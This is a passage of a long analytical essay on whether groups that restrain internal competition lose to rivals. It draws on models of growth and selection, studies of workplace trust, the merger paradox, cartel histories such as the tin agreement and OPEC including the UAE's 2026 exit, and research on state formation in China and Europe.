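If k is 0.25, the bloc produces 125 where its rival produces 100. It can spend a fifth of this, or 25, on its values and still have 100 left, so v can be as high as 0.20. The largest affordable v is always k/(1 + k):

| Gain from unity | Largest share of output the bloc can spend on its values |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9% |
| 25% | 20% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 100% | 50% |

The same calculation applies to the two growing blocs if growth is proportional to the output a bloc has left to invest. The bloc that grows by 2% instead of 3% gives up a third of its potential growth, so unity would have to raise its output by 50% for it to keep up. If unity raised its output by 25% and it spent only 10% of that output on its values, it would grow by almost 3.4% and hold 59% of the total after a century. A bloc can therefore put its values before *maximum* growth and still win, as long as its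 rivals waste more by quarrelling than it spends on those values.

That rival was disunited, but Bostrom's rivals are whole powers, and a power can be as orderly as the bloc while caring only about growth. If unity raises the rival's output by the same fraction k, the bloc keeps up only if (1 + k)(1 − v) is at least 1 + k, which is impossible for any v above zero. Multilevel selection makes this harder for the bloc because it removes internally divided groups and leaves opponents as well organised as the bloc.

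The bloc has its best chance if its rivals cannot copy its unity without also copying its values. For example, people may work harder, or trust each other more, in a society that looks after them when they are old. In that case, a rival that copied the bloc's laws and discipline but not its pensions would lose part of k. Finding out how often this happens requires studying actual firms, states and cultures, because it cannot be derived from Bostrom's argument or the equation.

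### Assadi's three ways out

Assadi, who wrote *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?* at the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the outcome Bostrom fears an *evolutionary future*, in which competition drives the world in a direction that almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future need not be bad, and something like it has happened before. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same area of land, so farmers tended to win when the two fought over land. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died out or took up farming. Most people probably would not have chosen this, but no one was in a position to choose for everybody.

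Assadi thinks that a world government, strong multilateral coordination or a strong defensive advantage could each prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban practices that benefit those who adopt them but that nobody wants everyone to adopt. It might grow out of existing international bodies, if national elites gradually gave up power to them, or one country might conquer the rest. Britain's share of world output rose from about 1% to about 15% during the Industrial Revolution. Assadi notes that a similar acceleration could raise a country's share from 15% today to something like 95%, though several countries might accelerate at once and leave the balance of power largely unchanged. No state has ever ruled the whole world, and one that did might not last.

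Strong multilateral coordination would let separate powers enforce limits on themselves. Assadi's example is the fishing community of Alanya in Turkey. In the 1970s its fishers limited the number of licences and divided the waters into numbered spots, spaced so that boats did not interfere with each other. Each fisher drew a spot by lot and moved to the next one every day, so everyone had a turn at the good ones. The fishers monitored and enforced the rules themselves.

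Rival powers find this harder because they hide their strength and cannot guarantee that they will keep their word. Suppose two states agree that one of them would have a 60% chance of winning a war. They could divide the disputed territory 60–40 instead of fighting. But the new land would make the stronger state even stronger, and the weaker one knows that its rival might soon come back for more. Assadi discusses some technical remedies, such as deposits that each side loses if it cheats, or robots that both sides build to enforce a treaty.

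Jointly built machines may not prevent cheating, as a programming contest in 2015 showed. Contestants had to write nuclear warhead inspection software that looked honest to experts reading the code but secretly gave false results. The winning program could accept an object with very little fissile material as a real warhead, so a state could take credit for dismantling weapons it still had. Assadi does not think anyone can yet say whether future technology will favour openness or deception.

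A bloc with a strong defensive advantage would not need its rivals to agree to anything. Hunter-gatherers on remote islands had this advantage until ships could reach them. In tens of billions of years, the expansion of the universe may give it to everybody by cutting groups of galaxies off from each other. But the protection may be temporary. If attackers must spend ten times as much as defenders, and both blocs in the growth example devote the same share of output to arms, the slower-growing bloc is safe for about 236 years.

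Assadi turns these conditions into a minimum probability:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong coordination, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither of the others)

Someone who gives each of these failures a 50% chance must therefore accept at least a 12.5% chance of an evolutionary future. The figure is a minimum because a way out might exist without anyone using it. For example, a world government might do nothing about competition. Assadi's probabilities are conditional on humanity surviving and keeping control of AI. If there is a 20% chance that humanity dies out or loses control, the minimum falls to 10%.

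The three conditions are related, so their probabilities shouldn't be multiplied as if they were independent. Whatever stopped states from forming a world government, such as deep mistrust, would probably also stop them from making strong agreements. If this raises the chance that coordination fails from 50% to 80%, the minimum rises from 12.5% to 20%. The formula also gives a true minimum only if an evolutionary future is certain when all three conditions are absent. Assadi finds it difficult to see how else humanity could avoid one, but does not prove that it couldn't. Someone who thinks an evolutionary future has a 60% chance in that case would multiply again by 0.6, which lowers the original 12.5% to 7.5%.

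### Competing now and enjoying the results later

One reason to doubt that certainty is that a group with unusual values could compete as hard as anyone for now and act on its values later. Assadi traces this idea to the researcher Carl Shulman, who applied it to the settlement of space. Suppose one civilisation wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives, and another only wants to spread. The first can send out probes at nearly the same speed as the second, and start creating happy lives once there is nowhere left to claim. The instruction to do this uses very little of a probe's memory, so it hardly slows the probe down. In the k and v condition, v stays close to zero until the race ends.

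*The Future of Darwinism* (Tomasik, 2013) quotes and discusses a more general version of the argument, made by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future, for whatever reason, has grounds to survive, gather resources and keep rivals from taking everything. In his view, kind people have lost to ambitious ones in the past largely because few creatures plan far ahead, so those who like helping others do it straight away while those who like power pursue it. Once agents plan properly, he expects both groups to seek power first. Selection would then favour patience rather than particular values, much as patient investors end up richer than impatient ones.

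Tomasik accepts that this could save altruism from extinction but expects it to survive only as a minority value. Corporations, armies and rich people plan ahead too. An egoist who expects to live for billions of years has as much reason as any altruist to care what happens in a million years. Tomasik also doubts that thinking so far ahead gives much advantage over a politically skilled rival who plans a few decades ahead. Much of today's kindness comes from feelings rather than strategy, and selection might still remove that part.

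Neil Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, uses a simple model of competing groups to show that patience can also favour people with terrible aims. Patient altruists start as 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for people who care only about the near future. With only these two groups, the altruists eventually take over. Crawford then adds fanatics, who care just as much about the future but want something terrible from it. They start at 0.2% and spread at a rate of 1.8. The altruists' share now peaks at just over 20%, when the fanatics already make up about half the population, and then declines.

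Crawford chose these rates to make a point and admits that no fanatical group is likely to keep such a lead forever. The argument about caution is more persuasive. Altruists who take the future seriously know that a drastic step could be a disaster and that they might later change their minds about what is good, so they may hesitate while people with fewer doubts act. But the altruists may also be better at compromise, which would win them allies, so Crawford concludes only that nobody should be confident about who will win.

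Even a successful patient group needs the competition to end. If it matches its rival's 3% growth for a century and then starts spending on its values, it will begin to lose ground as it would have at the start, though from a better position. It still needs one of Assadi's ways out, and a defensive advantage would suit it best. The group must also keep its values while it waits. Bostrom points out that values can change as people learn, alter themselves and have children. After several generations of living only for growth, the group may forget why it wanted to grow.

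Some values have to be acted on now. A bloc that wants to create happy lives can grow first and create them later, but one that wants to avoid a dangerous experiment cannot run it now and be careful afterwards. Nor can a bloc postpone peace, or leisure for people who are alive today. Patience therefore helps groups that care about what eventually exists more than it helps those that want to limit what anyone does in the meantime.

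### When less competition makes a better competitor

Another reply is that relief from competition can make a group stronger. In *Studies On Slack*, Scott Alexander (2020) imagines a planet of eyeless animals. An eye needs three parts that must evolve separately. Each part makes the animal need 1% more food, and none is useful without the other two. An animal with a complete eye would outcompete every other animal on the planet. But if competition is fierce, an animal with only one part always loses to an animal with none, so eyes never evolve. They can evolve if competition eases, perhaps because a disaster has emptied the land and left plenty of food for a few dozen generations.

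An animal cannot give itself this relief from competition, or *slack*, because any animal that competes less hard than its neighbours dies out. A group with enforceable rules can sometimes provide it for its members. A university researcher who is reviewed every year does best by publishing fashionable papers, even if a ten-year project would achieve far more. Universities can relieve this pressure by offering tenure, and because they compete for fame, those whose rules produce the best research should gain. Slack of this kind is a productive restraint, though it looks like a disadvantage at first.

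In the growth example, suppose that the slower bloc grows by 2% for fifty years, then by 4% once its long projects pay off. Its share falls to 38%, then returns to half about fifty years later. During the first fifty years, Bostrom's argument would have implied that the bloc was going to lose. Whether it survives long enough to recover depends on how soon its rival can harm it.

The distance between rivals can decide which one wins, as Scott Alexander illustrates with the strategy game *Civilization*. Rome puts everything into axes and attacks, while China develops its economy. If they start close together, Rome wins. If they start far apart, China has high walls and longbows by the time the Romans arrive, and can defeat them easily. When Rome and China are neighbours and both choose axes, they wear each other out, and the Aztecs, who have spent centuries building in peace, cross the ocean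 and conquer them. Two rivals who foresee this have a reason to make peace.

A game can show only that the reasoning is consistent, but Scott Alexander gives a real example from the Japanese car industry. After the Second World War, high tariffs protected Japanese carmakers from American companies that were much better at the time. Toyota used the time to develop more efficient methods, and its cars eventually sold well in America despite American tariffs. Alexander presents this as an outsider's understanding of the history, and a single success doesn't show how many protected industries stayed bad.

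He does not claim that less competition is always better. Without competition, a few animals might acquire eyes by chance, but eyes would not spread. While Xerox had a monopoly on photocopiers, its laboratory invented laser printing and much of the modern personal computer, but it was not the first company to bring the personal computer to market. Toyota needed both protection at home and customers abroad who were free to choose its cars.

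Slack does not help a bloc with a value that never increases its earnings. The six bakers who close on Sundays may come back rested and bake better bread, in which case their rule may turn out to be productive. But if the bread is no better and they still want the day off, they have to cover the lost sales from what they earn during the week. And when slack does produce something better, rivals can copy the result without having waited for it. American carmakers eventually adopted many of Toyota's methods, after losing customers for decades.

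## When do firms gain by restraining competition?

A firm is a bloc in the sense that its members could compete with each other over customers, budgets and promotions, but its rules and habits limit how far they do. Toyota's factories, for example, do not try to undersell each other. Firms can also restrain competition among themselves, as Toyota and Nissan would if they agreed to keep their prices up. When workers stop undermining each other, their firm becomes a harder competitor for outsiders. A price agreement between firms instead helps competitors that stay out of it, because the firms in the agreement charge more.

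### Rivals outside, trust inside

If multilevel selection works on firms, competition from other firms should favour those whose workers cooperate. Francois, Fujiwara and van Ypersele (2018), in *The origins of human prosociality*, looked for this effect in surveys and in the laboratory. They measured cooperativeness by asking people whether others can generally be trusted.

Researchers studied 614 American workers who took part in a national survey in 2004. For each worker's industry, they calculated the share of sales made by firms outside the fifty largest. This was 87% for used-car dealers and 1.2% for chocolate makers. Where the share was ten percentage points higher, workers were 1.9 points more likely to say that people can usually be trusted, after allowing for income, education and other personal differences. But this may be because trusting people prefer to work in those industries.

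To get better evidence of causation, Francois and colleagues used a change in banking law. In the 1970s, American states began admitting banks from other states, in different years. Credit became easier to get, and more firms opened and closed. Trust did not change for the first three years after a state's reform, then began to rise by an estimated 1.6 percentage points a year. At that rate, trust would rise 16 points in a decade, which is a lot to attribute to banking rules. Easier credit may also have made people more trusting for reasons unrelated to their workplace.

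German data from 2003 to 2013 follow the same people from job to job, and about a quarter of the observations involve someone who had changed industry. People's trust tended to rise when they moved to a more competitive industry and fall when they moved to a less competitive one. An increase of 0.1 on a competition index from 0 to 1 was associated with an increase of about 4.5 percentage points in trust. Higher pay does not explain this, since people who moved to more competitive industries earned slightly less, if anything. They also had not been growing more trusting before they moved.

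The laboratory experiment, in Paris, used a common pot like the one in Gürerk's experiment, but with people in pairs. Each person had 10 euros a round, and every euro put into the pot paid 75 cents to each partner. Partners changed after each of the 19 rounds. In pairs without rivals, the median contribution started at about 2 euros and fell below 1. Other pairs got their share of the pot only if they had put in at least as much as a rival pair. Their median contribution started below 5 euros and soon rose above 6, where it stayed until the last round. Afterwards, 67% of the people who had faced rivals said others can be trusted, compared with 51% of the rest.

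People became more trusting after seeing large contributions, and it made no difference whether these came from a partner, who made them richer, or from a rival, who made them poorer. They seem to have been learning what other people are like rather than feeling pleased with their winnings. Francois and colleagues say it is hard to tell whether such a short exposure has a permanent effect, but they think years in a workplace are more likely to have one.

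The four kinds of evidence have different weaknesses and support the same conclusion, so competition between firms probably makes workers somewhat more trusting. It is less clear that selection is responsible. In the experiment, no pair failed or expanded, and contributing became a sensible choice because a pair that gave less than its rival lost its share. No one measured whether firms with trusting workers outperformed the others, which is the most important question for a bloc.

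The competition also has to be between groups. Liu, Lin and Xin (2014), in *The Effects of Within- and Between-Group Competition on Trust and Trustworthiness*, had acquaintances play an investment game, in which one player entrusts money to another. Players were less trustworthy when they competed with members of their own group than when they competed with other groups or with nobody. A firm that ranks its staff against each other for bonuses may lose some of the cooperation that competition with other firms would otherwise encourage.

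### Eight firms out of ten are not enough

Firms restrain competition with each other to raise their profits at their customers' expense. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983) showed in *Losses From Horizontal Merger* that this can lower the firms' profits instead, even if none of them cheats and the agreement costs nothing to run.

Suppose ten identical firms sell the same product and each decides how much to make. The price is 1 − Q, where Q is their total output, and production is free. Each firm chooses the output that earns it the most given what the others make. With n independent firms, each makes 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)², so each of the ten makes 1/11 and earns 1/121.

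Eight of them combine, by merging or by forming a cartel that everyone obeys, and act as a single firm. Before combining, they made 8/11 in total, or 0.73, and earned 8/121, or 0.066. If the two outsiders left their output alone, the eight would do best by cutting theirs to 0.41, and would earn 0.167. But the cut raises the price, so the outsiders expand, and the eight cut further. The market settles with three equal sellers, each making 1/4 and earning 1/16, or 0.0625. The eight have lost about 5% of their profit, while each outsider earns more than seven times what it did before.

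| Firms that combine | Their joint profit before | Their joint profit after | Each outsider's profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.017 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 5 | 0.041 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| 8 | 0.066 | 0.063 | 0.063 |
| 9 | 0.074 | 0.111 | 0.111 |
| 10 | 0.083 | 0.250 | none left |

Nine firms must combine before it pays. In general, m firms out of n gain if

1/(n − m + 2)² > m/(n + 1)²

This never holds when m is less than 80% of n. Four firms out of five exactly break even, and larger industries require a higher share. In an industry of 100 firms, 92 would have to join. Economists call this the merger paradox, because firms do merge. Part of the explanation is that real mergers can cut costs, which this model leaves out. The model also lets outsiders expand immediately and without limit, at no extra cost. If they need ten years to build a factory, a much smaller bloc can profit in the meantime.

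### When firms choose prices instead

The 80% rule also depends on firms choosing how much to produce. In 1985 the economists Raymond Deneckere and Carl Davidson studied firms that sell somewhat different products and compete on price. In their model, a group of any size profits by combining, although the firms outside the group gain even more.

Three bakeries make different kinds of bread. When one raises its price, half of the customers it loses switch to the other two in equal numbers, and the rest buy no bread. Suppose each bakery earns a profit of 100 when all three set their prices independently. If two of them start setting prices together, each can charge more, because some of the customers it loses will go to its partner. With straight-line demand, they raise their margins by 17%. The third bakery earns more by raising its own margin by 4% than by keeping its price down, and it still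 gains some of their customers. The partners now earn 103 each, and the outsider earns 109.

Outsiders who compete on quantity respond to a cartel's restraint by producing more, which partly undoes the restraint, while outsiders who compete on price respond by raising their prices, which reinforces it. In both cases the outsiders do better than the members without giving anything up, so each firm would usually prefer to stay out and let the others form the cartel.

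### Who would leave, and who would join?

A cartel is stable if no member would do better by leaving and no outsider would do better by joining, given how the others would adjust. A cartel of all three bakeries is stable because each earns 112.5, and one that left would earn only 109. If there are ten bakeries, and half of the sales that any one loses still go to the others, each again earns 112.5 in a complete cartel, but one that left would earn 121. The remaining nine would hardly lower their prices, so the bakery that left would get most of the benefit of their restraint without exercising any itself.

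The ten quantity-setting firms fail the test more clearly. A complete cartel is large enough to profit, and each member earns 0.025, a tenth of the total of 0.25. But any firm that left would face the other nine as a single competitor and earn 0.111, more than four times as much. No smaller cartel is stable in that market either.

Firms that expect to meet again can change this by threatening a price war. *What Determines Cartel Success?* (Levenstein and Suslow, 2006) sets out the usual condition for n firms that sell the same product and compete on price. A firm that undercuts the agreed price can take nearly the whole cartel profit for one period, but then the cartel collapses. A firm that keeps to the agreed price gets 1/n of the profit in every period. Keeping to it is at least as profitable as undercutting if a dollar of next period's profit is worth at least 1 − 1/n dollars today. That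 minimum is 50 cents for two firms and 90 cents for ten, so larger cartels need more patient members.

### How long cartels last

The economist George Stigler argued in 1964 that secret price cuts would eventually ruin any cartel. Levenstein and Suslow compared this with dozens of studies of actual cartels. In samples covering many cartels, the average lifespan ranged from 3.7 to 10 years. Many cartels broke up within a year, but in most samples between 12% and 37% lasted a decade or more. The De Beers diamond cartel lasted a hundred years before it first broke down.

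Later figures are similar. *How Long Do Cartels Last in Developing Countries?* covers all 120 cartels that Brazil's competition authority punished up to 2022. They lasted four years on average, though about a fifth lasted less than three months. Researchers mostly know about cartels that prosecutors caught or that left good records, so nobody knows whether the rest last longer. Some cartels also exist on paper for years without much effect on prices, so their recorded duration can be misleading.

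Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels break up more often because new competitors enter or members fail to agree on new terms than because members cheat. Members can learn to bargain over time. Swedish brewers failed repeatedly before they formed a cartel with better controls in 1894, and the one they formed in 1906 lasted fifty years. But entry becomes more likely as a cartel ages, because outsiders have had longer to respond to its high prices. American salt producers in the nineteenth century tried many arrangements, some with help from state governments, and each collapsed within a year or two because it was too easy to start making salt.

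Successful cartels put more work into watching their members than into punishing them. In the citric acid cartel of the early 1990s, the companies shared their sales figures every month, and any company over its quota at the end of the year had to buy acid from one that was under. This removed the incentive to cheat without starting a price war, which would have hurt everyone. Levenstein and Suslow's later paper, *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, found that cartels with such a compensation plan were significantly less likely to break up, while those that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to. Retaliation may not have caused the breakups, since a cartel that resorts to it is probably in trouble already.

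### Tin: a bloc that paid its outsiders

Governments can give a cartel powers that private companies lack, such as control over exports. The International Tin Agreement, which began in 1956, was meant to keep the price of tin within a fixed range. Its members included both tin-mining and tin-buying countries, so it was not purely a sellers' cartel. When the price was too low, its council could limit members' exports or buy tin and store it. According to *Conduct Unbecoming*, a history of the agreement's collapse (Mallory, 1990), the price stayed within the range about 70% of the time in the first 23 years.

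The trouble started with a recession. In 1981 the world used only 85% of the tin it produced. The council still raised its target range late that year, and it imposed strict export limits the following April. Bolivia and the United States had decided not to join the latest version of the agreement, and Brazil, which had some of the cheapest mines in the world, had never been a member.

For three years, members of the International Tin Council exported almost 40% less tin than before. Brazil, which was not a member, raised its exports by more than half in 1984 alone, to 14,278 tonnes, over a tenth of the world total. Smugglers in Southeast Asia sold about the same amount, so tin from member countries was evading the agreement too. To hold the price up, the council bought 51,665 tonnes in 1982, more than a quarter of normal annual world consumption, and kept buying with borrowed money. In effect,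 the members cut their own production and borrowed to maintain a price that helped Brazil expand.

By 1985 the council's officials were warning of insolvency. The council could have lowered the price it was defending, but Malaysia opposed this and had enough votes to block it. It could also have tightened the export limits, but the producers feared that non-members would fill the gap. They asked Brazil to hold back or join, and Brazil refused. On 24 October 1985 the manager of the stockpile telephoned the London Metal Exchange to announce that the money had run out. The council owed about £900 million. The price of tin collapsed, and mines around the world closed, putting tens of thousands of miners out of work.

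Mallory blames the collapse on the council's secrecy, careless lenders and bad luck with exchange rates, as well as on outsiders. The council set its target price in Malaysian currency but borrowed mostly in pounds. When the pound fell, the tin it had to buy became more expensive, and when the pound recovered in 1985, the tin it had pledged to its lenders lost value. The council might have lasted longer if it had accepted a lower price. *The Collapse of the International Tin Agreement* (1986) concludes that such agreements need both realistic prices and control of a high proportion of production.

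The producers tried again without the buyers, through an association they had founded in 1983. The Christian Science Monitor's *World Tin Producers Battle Glut* reported that Brazil and China, which together mined about 40% of the world's tin, stayed outside the association at first. According to Thoburn's *The tin industry since the collapse of the International Tin Agreement*, their sales did much to make its limits ineffective.

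### OPEC: sixty-six years with outsiders

The Organization of the Petroleum Exporting Countries (OPEC) has lasted far longer than most cartels. Five countries founded it in 1960, and in the early 1970s its members produced about half of the world's oil. After the price rises of 1973 and 1979, oil companies drilled in places such as the North Sea, Alaska and Mexico, while customers used less oil. By 1985 OPEC's share was below a third. Saudi Arabia had defended the price by cutting its own production from about 10 million barrels a day in 1980 to less than 4 million. It then gave up and raised production, and the average price fell by about half in 1986.

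In 2016 OPEC responded to producers outside the group by forming a wider alliance, OPEC+, with some of them, including Russia and Kazakhstan. According to US government estimates reported in Asianet Newsable's *UAE's OPEC exit shrinks group's global oil production share*, OPEC produced 35% of the world's crude oil in 2025, and OPEC+ about 46%.

Both shares are far below 80%, yet OPEC has often raised the price and profited from it. Producers outside OPEC cannot expand immediately, as the firms in the merger paradox can, because they need years to find and develop new fields. Their oil also often costs more to extract than Saudi Arabia's. OPEC can therefore earn a great deal before they increase output. Its members also have goals besides profit, such as political influence and stability at home, so it might survive losses that would break up a private cartel. Levenstein and Suslow left it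 out of their survey partly for this reason.

On 1 May 2026 the United Arab Emirates left both OPEC and OPEC+, after almost sixty years as a member. It had spent heavily on new wells, and Varghese's *How much control does OPEC still have over oil prices* puts its capacity at about 4.85 million barrels a day, against an OPEC+ baseline of about 3.5 million. The American estimate is lower, at 4.2 million, but by either figure the UAE could produce more oil than the agreement allowed it to sell. Without the UAE, OPEC's share of production in 2025 would have been 31%, and that of OPEC+ about 42%. Hindustan Times' *What is OPEC, OPEC+ and why the UAE no longer want to* counts eleven remaining OPEC members.

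A rough calculation shows why the Emirates might leave while Saudi Arabia stays. The Emirates produced 3.4 million barrels a day in 2025. If leaving let them sell another million, their revenue would fall only if the price dropped by more than 23%, ignoring extraction costs. Saudi Arabia produced 9.3 million, so a price drop of only 10% would cancel its gain from the same extra million. The largest producer loses the most from a lower price and ends up restricting output the most, while a mid-sized producer can leave the restrictions to others.

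The Emirates exported about a million barrels a day more in June than in May, according to the Korean journalist 정 (2026), in *[월드아이] 회원국 이탈에 美 원유 증산까지⋯흔들리는 OPEC+*. The war in Iran had disrupted shipping through the Strait of Hormuz, so it is hard to say how much of the increase came from leaving OPEC+.

Iraq may be the next member to leave OPEC+, and has warned that it could do so unless its quota goes up. The alliance had hired consultants to measure how much each member could produce, so that it could base its 2027 quotas on the results. They put Iraq's capacity at 4.9 million barrels a day, but Iraq says it is 5.2 million. Astakhova, Ghaddar and Lawler (2026) reported in *OPEC+ fails to make progress on key 2027 decisions as rifts emerge* that the alliance met on 29 November 2026, kept its existing targets for the first quarter of 2027 and put off the decision on later quotas, possibly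 until June. Kazakhstan also disputes its assessment, and in October it was producing 1.76 million barrels a day against a quota of 1.63 million.

Outsiders are making the bargaining harder. The Trump administration urged Iraq and Venezuela to leave OPEC, 정 reports, although it stopped pressing Venezuela after the Saudi crown prince intervened. The United States, Canada, Brazil, Argentina and Guyana raised their combined production by 1.6 million barrels a day in 2026, and the International Energy Agency expects them to add another 1.1 million in 2027. The agency also expects world production to exceed consumption by 3.8 million barrels a day that year, as Gulf oil returns to the market. OPEC+ could cut production to support the price, but it would have a smaller share of the market than before, and the Emirates would be among the producers free to sell more.

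## Have states that restrained competition lost to states that did not?

A state is a stricter kind of bloc than OPEC, because most states can stop their provinces from leaving and OPEC could not stop the Emirates. Provinces still have reasons to leave. Turchin, in *Multilevel Selection II*, describes a provincial ruler who dislikes taking orders from the capital and would rather keep the province's taxes. If most of the dukes in a kingdom feel this way, the king cannot coerce them all. The Carolingian empire broke up like this in the ninth century, first into large parts such as France and Germany, then into duchies, and in some places into single castles.

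Over the past 10,000 years, larger states have tended to replace smaller ones. Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models, thinks this is because large states usually win wars against small ones. On this account, a duke's obedience to his king is a productive restraint, because kingdoms whose dukes disobey tend to lose wars and disappear.

### A simulated Old World

*War, space, and the evolution of Old World complex societies* (Turchin, Currie and colleagues, 2013) turns this idea into a simulation of Africa, Europe and Asia between 1500 BCE and 1500 CE. The simulation divides the map into squares 100 km across. Every square with farming starts as an independent state and can hold "ultrasocial" traits, meaning norms and institutions that help huge numbers of strangers cooperate. Examples are trust in people of other ethnic groups and a professional civil service. A square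 occasionally gains such a trait but is much more likely to lose one, because the traits are a burden on the people who maintain them.

States then attack their neighbours. The side with more squares and more traits per square is more likely to win, and any square it captures may adopt its traits. Captured squares adopt traits more often where military technology is advanced. In the simulation, that technology spreads from the Eurasian steppe, the grassland whose nomads brought chariots and cavalry to the farming states.

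Turchin and colleagues tested the result against historical atlases, which they used to work out how often each square had belonged to a large state. The simulation accounted for 65% of the variation, but only 16% when military technology had no effect in it. In the full simulation, as in history, the first large states appeared in Egypt, Mesopotamia and northern China.

Madge, Colavizza and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Simulations of Imperial Dynamics and Conflict in the Ancient World*, rebuilt the simulation and got much the same fit. They then changed one rule so that states preferred weaker neighbours as targets instead of choosing at random.

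| Period | Original | Rebuilt | Rebuilt, with attacks on the weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1500–500 BCE | 56% | 66% | 22% |
| 500 BCE–500 CE | 65% | 66% | 39% |
| 500–1500 CE | 48% | 49% | 26% |

*Share of the variation between squares that each version explains*

With the new rule, large states spread almost everywhere, including places that historically had few of them, and it hardly mattered where cavalry began. This is a problem for the model because real rulers do look for weak neighbours. A version with other settings readjusted might fit better, but the good fit depends on an assumption that few historians would accept. The model also fits only averages. In any single run, none of the states looks much like Rome, and most are tiny because each has at least a 5% chance of falling apart every two years.

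Thomas (2014), in *If we have mis-communicated, should we call the whole thing off?*, objected that nothing in the simulation makes its "ultrasocial traits" social, so they could be any asset that gives a region power. Turchin and colleagues replied that the traits differ from ordinary assets because they benefit the whole group while costing its parts. But the simulation represents that cost only by making the traits easier to lose than to gain, which is also true of an ordinary asset like a road network. Thomas also wanted the simulation tested against a rival model in which complex societies spread out from the early river civilisations without war. That seems fair, because the simulation shows only that war could have spread cooperative institutions in roughly the right places, not that it did.

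### Iron, horses and larger states

Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, tested the idea statistically. They used data on 373 societies in 35 parts of the world from Seshat, a database of past societies. For each century, they recorded a society's size, its levels of hierarchy and the sophistication of its government. They then tried more than 100,000 combinations of 17 factors to find which factors in one century best predicted these measures in the next.

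Farming and war came out on top. The best single predictor was the arrival of iron and cavalry, and the variety of a society's weapons and armour, a stand-in for how intense its wars were, helped as well. Public works, markets, money and belief in gods who punish wrongdoing added little or nothing. For size, the best equation was

S′ = −0.24 + 1.2S − 0.04S² + 0.10A + 0.00002L + 0.16H

S is the size score in one century and S′ the score in the next. One point means roughly ten times as many people and as much land. A is the farm yield in tonnes per hectare, L the number of years since farming began, and H rises from 0 to 2 when a region gets both iron and cavalry. Take a region with a yield of 1.5 tonnes and 3,000 years of farming behind it. Without iron and cavalry, its size settles at about 4.8. With them it climbs to about 6.2, which is some twenty times larger. (The coefficients are rounded,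 so this is only a rough figure.)

About 70% of that climb happens within four centuries. Big Think reports that the anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder questioned whether cavalry can explain empires that arose 300 to 400 years after it. The equation implies that growth should take about that long, but Turchin and colleagues fitted it to the same history, so the agreement is not independent support. Another anthropologist, William Taylor, points out that archaeologists are unsure when people began to ride horses, which makes any measured delay uncertain too.

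The direction of cause is better established. Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues (2021) found in *Rise of the war machines* that the size and government of states did not predict military technology, which is evidence against the idea that large states simply invented better weapons. Stateless people on the steppe, for example, were the first to fight on horseback.

How horses affected the size of states is less clear. The 2022 study attributes the Aztecs' small territory to the need to move troops and supplies on foot, and notes that the Incas, who built a vast empire without horses or iron, had llamas. If transport was the limit, horses may have enlarged states by carrying soldiers and orders further, whether or not war was eliminating uncooperative states. The database records weapons and state sizes, but not which kingdoms fell because their dukes would not cooperate.

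The simpler versions of this story fit Europe poorly. The political scientist Scott Abramson examined all European states between 1100 and 1790 in *The Economic Origins of the Territorial State* (2017). He found that small states continued to thrive during the centuries when war was supposed to be eliminating them, since prosperous towns could pay for their own defence.

So war probably favoured states that could hold together, though by how much is unclear. This is only weak evidence of how states fared when they held back from something that would have made them stronger. Three histories bear more directly on that question.

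### China's peace and Europe's wars

For most of the time between 1400 and 1800, one government ruled China, while Europe had dozens that fought each other constantly. The economic historian Philip Hoffman argues in *Why Did Europe Conquer the World?* (2015) that this is why Europeans ended up with better guns.

In Hoffman's model two rulers want a prize worth P, which may be land or simply glory. A ruler who wants to compete must pay a fixed cost b to set up an army and the taxes to fund it, and then decides how much strength to buy. Strength costs the first ruler c₁ per unit and the second, weaker ruler c₂. Each ruler's chance of winning equals that ruler's share of the total strength. Both will fight only if

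P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Suppose the prize is worth 100 and the fixed cost is 10. If the rulers have equal costs, the prize must be worth at least 40 for both to fight, so they do, and each spends another 25 on strength. If strength costs the second ruler three times as much, the prize would have to be worth at least 160, so the second ruler stays at home and the first takes the prize. Hoffman assumes that armies improve their weapons by using them, so weapons improve faster when rulers spend more on war. Evenly matched rivals therefore develop better guns, while an unchallenged ruler's guns don't improve.

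Apart from the nomads to the north, China's neighbors usually did not dare to challenge its emperor. Early guns were little use against fast horsemen, so much of China's military spending went to cavalry and other older methods. European kings were closer to each other in strength, fought mostly against armies like their own, and collected many times more tax per head than China did.

Walter Scheidel, a historian of the ancient world, extends the argument beyond guns in *Escape from Rome* (2019). After Rome fell, no one again ruled most of Europe's people. Kings, cities, nobles and the Church all held some power, and an inventor or heretic whom one ruler disliked could often move to another's lands. Scheidel thinks modern economic growth needed this division, though division alone was not enough. China, by contrast, kept reuniting, in part because the threat from the steppe favored large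 states. Turchin attributes large states in general to the same threat.

Other historians dispute how early the difference appeared. Tonio Andrade shows in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016) that China's armies innovated quickly whenever they had serious wars to fight. In 1662 the Chinese commander Koxinga drove the Dutch out of their main fort on Taiwan. Andrade dates the real military gap to the long peace after about 1760, which supports Hoffman's mechanism but has it operating over decades rather than centuries. Kenneth Pomeranz argues in *The Great Divergence* (2000) that the richest part of China was about as prosperous as England until the late eighteenth century, when coal and American land helped England pull ahead. Later estimates put the economic gap earlier. India is hard to explain by division alone, since it was also divided and often at war in the eighteenth century, yet it ended up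 under British rule. Hoffman answers that Indian rulers found it harder to raise taxes. This is plausible, but each such answer makes the theory harder to test, especially with only one China and one Europe to compare.

China's unity also had large benefits. Its population grew from about 150 million in 1700 to more than 400 million in 1850. Europe developed its better guns through wars such as the Thirty Years' War, which killed perhaps a fifth or more of the people in the German lands. The rulers who chose these wars suffered little from them.

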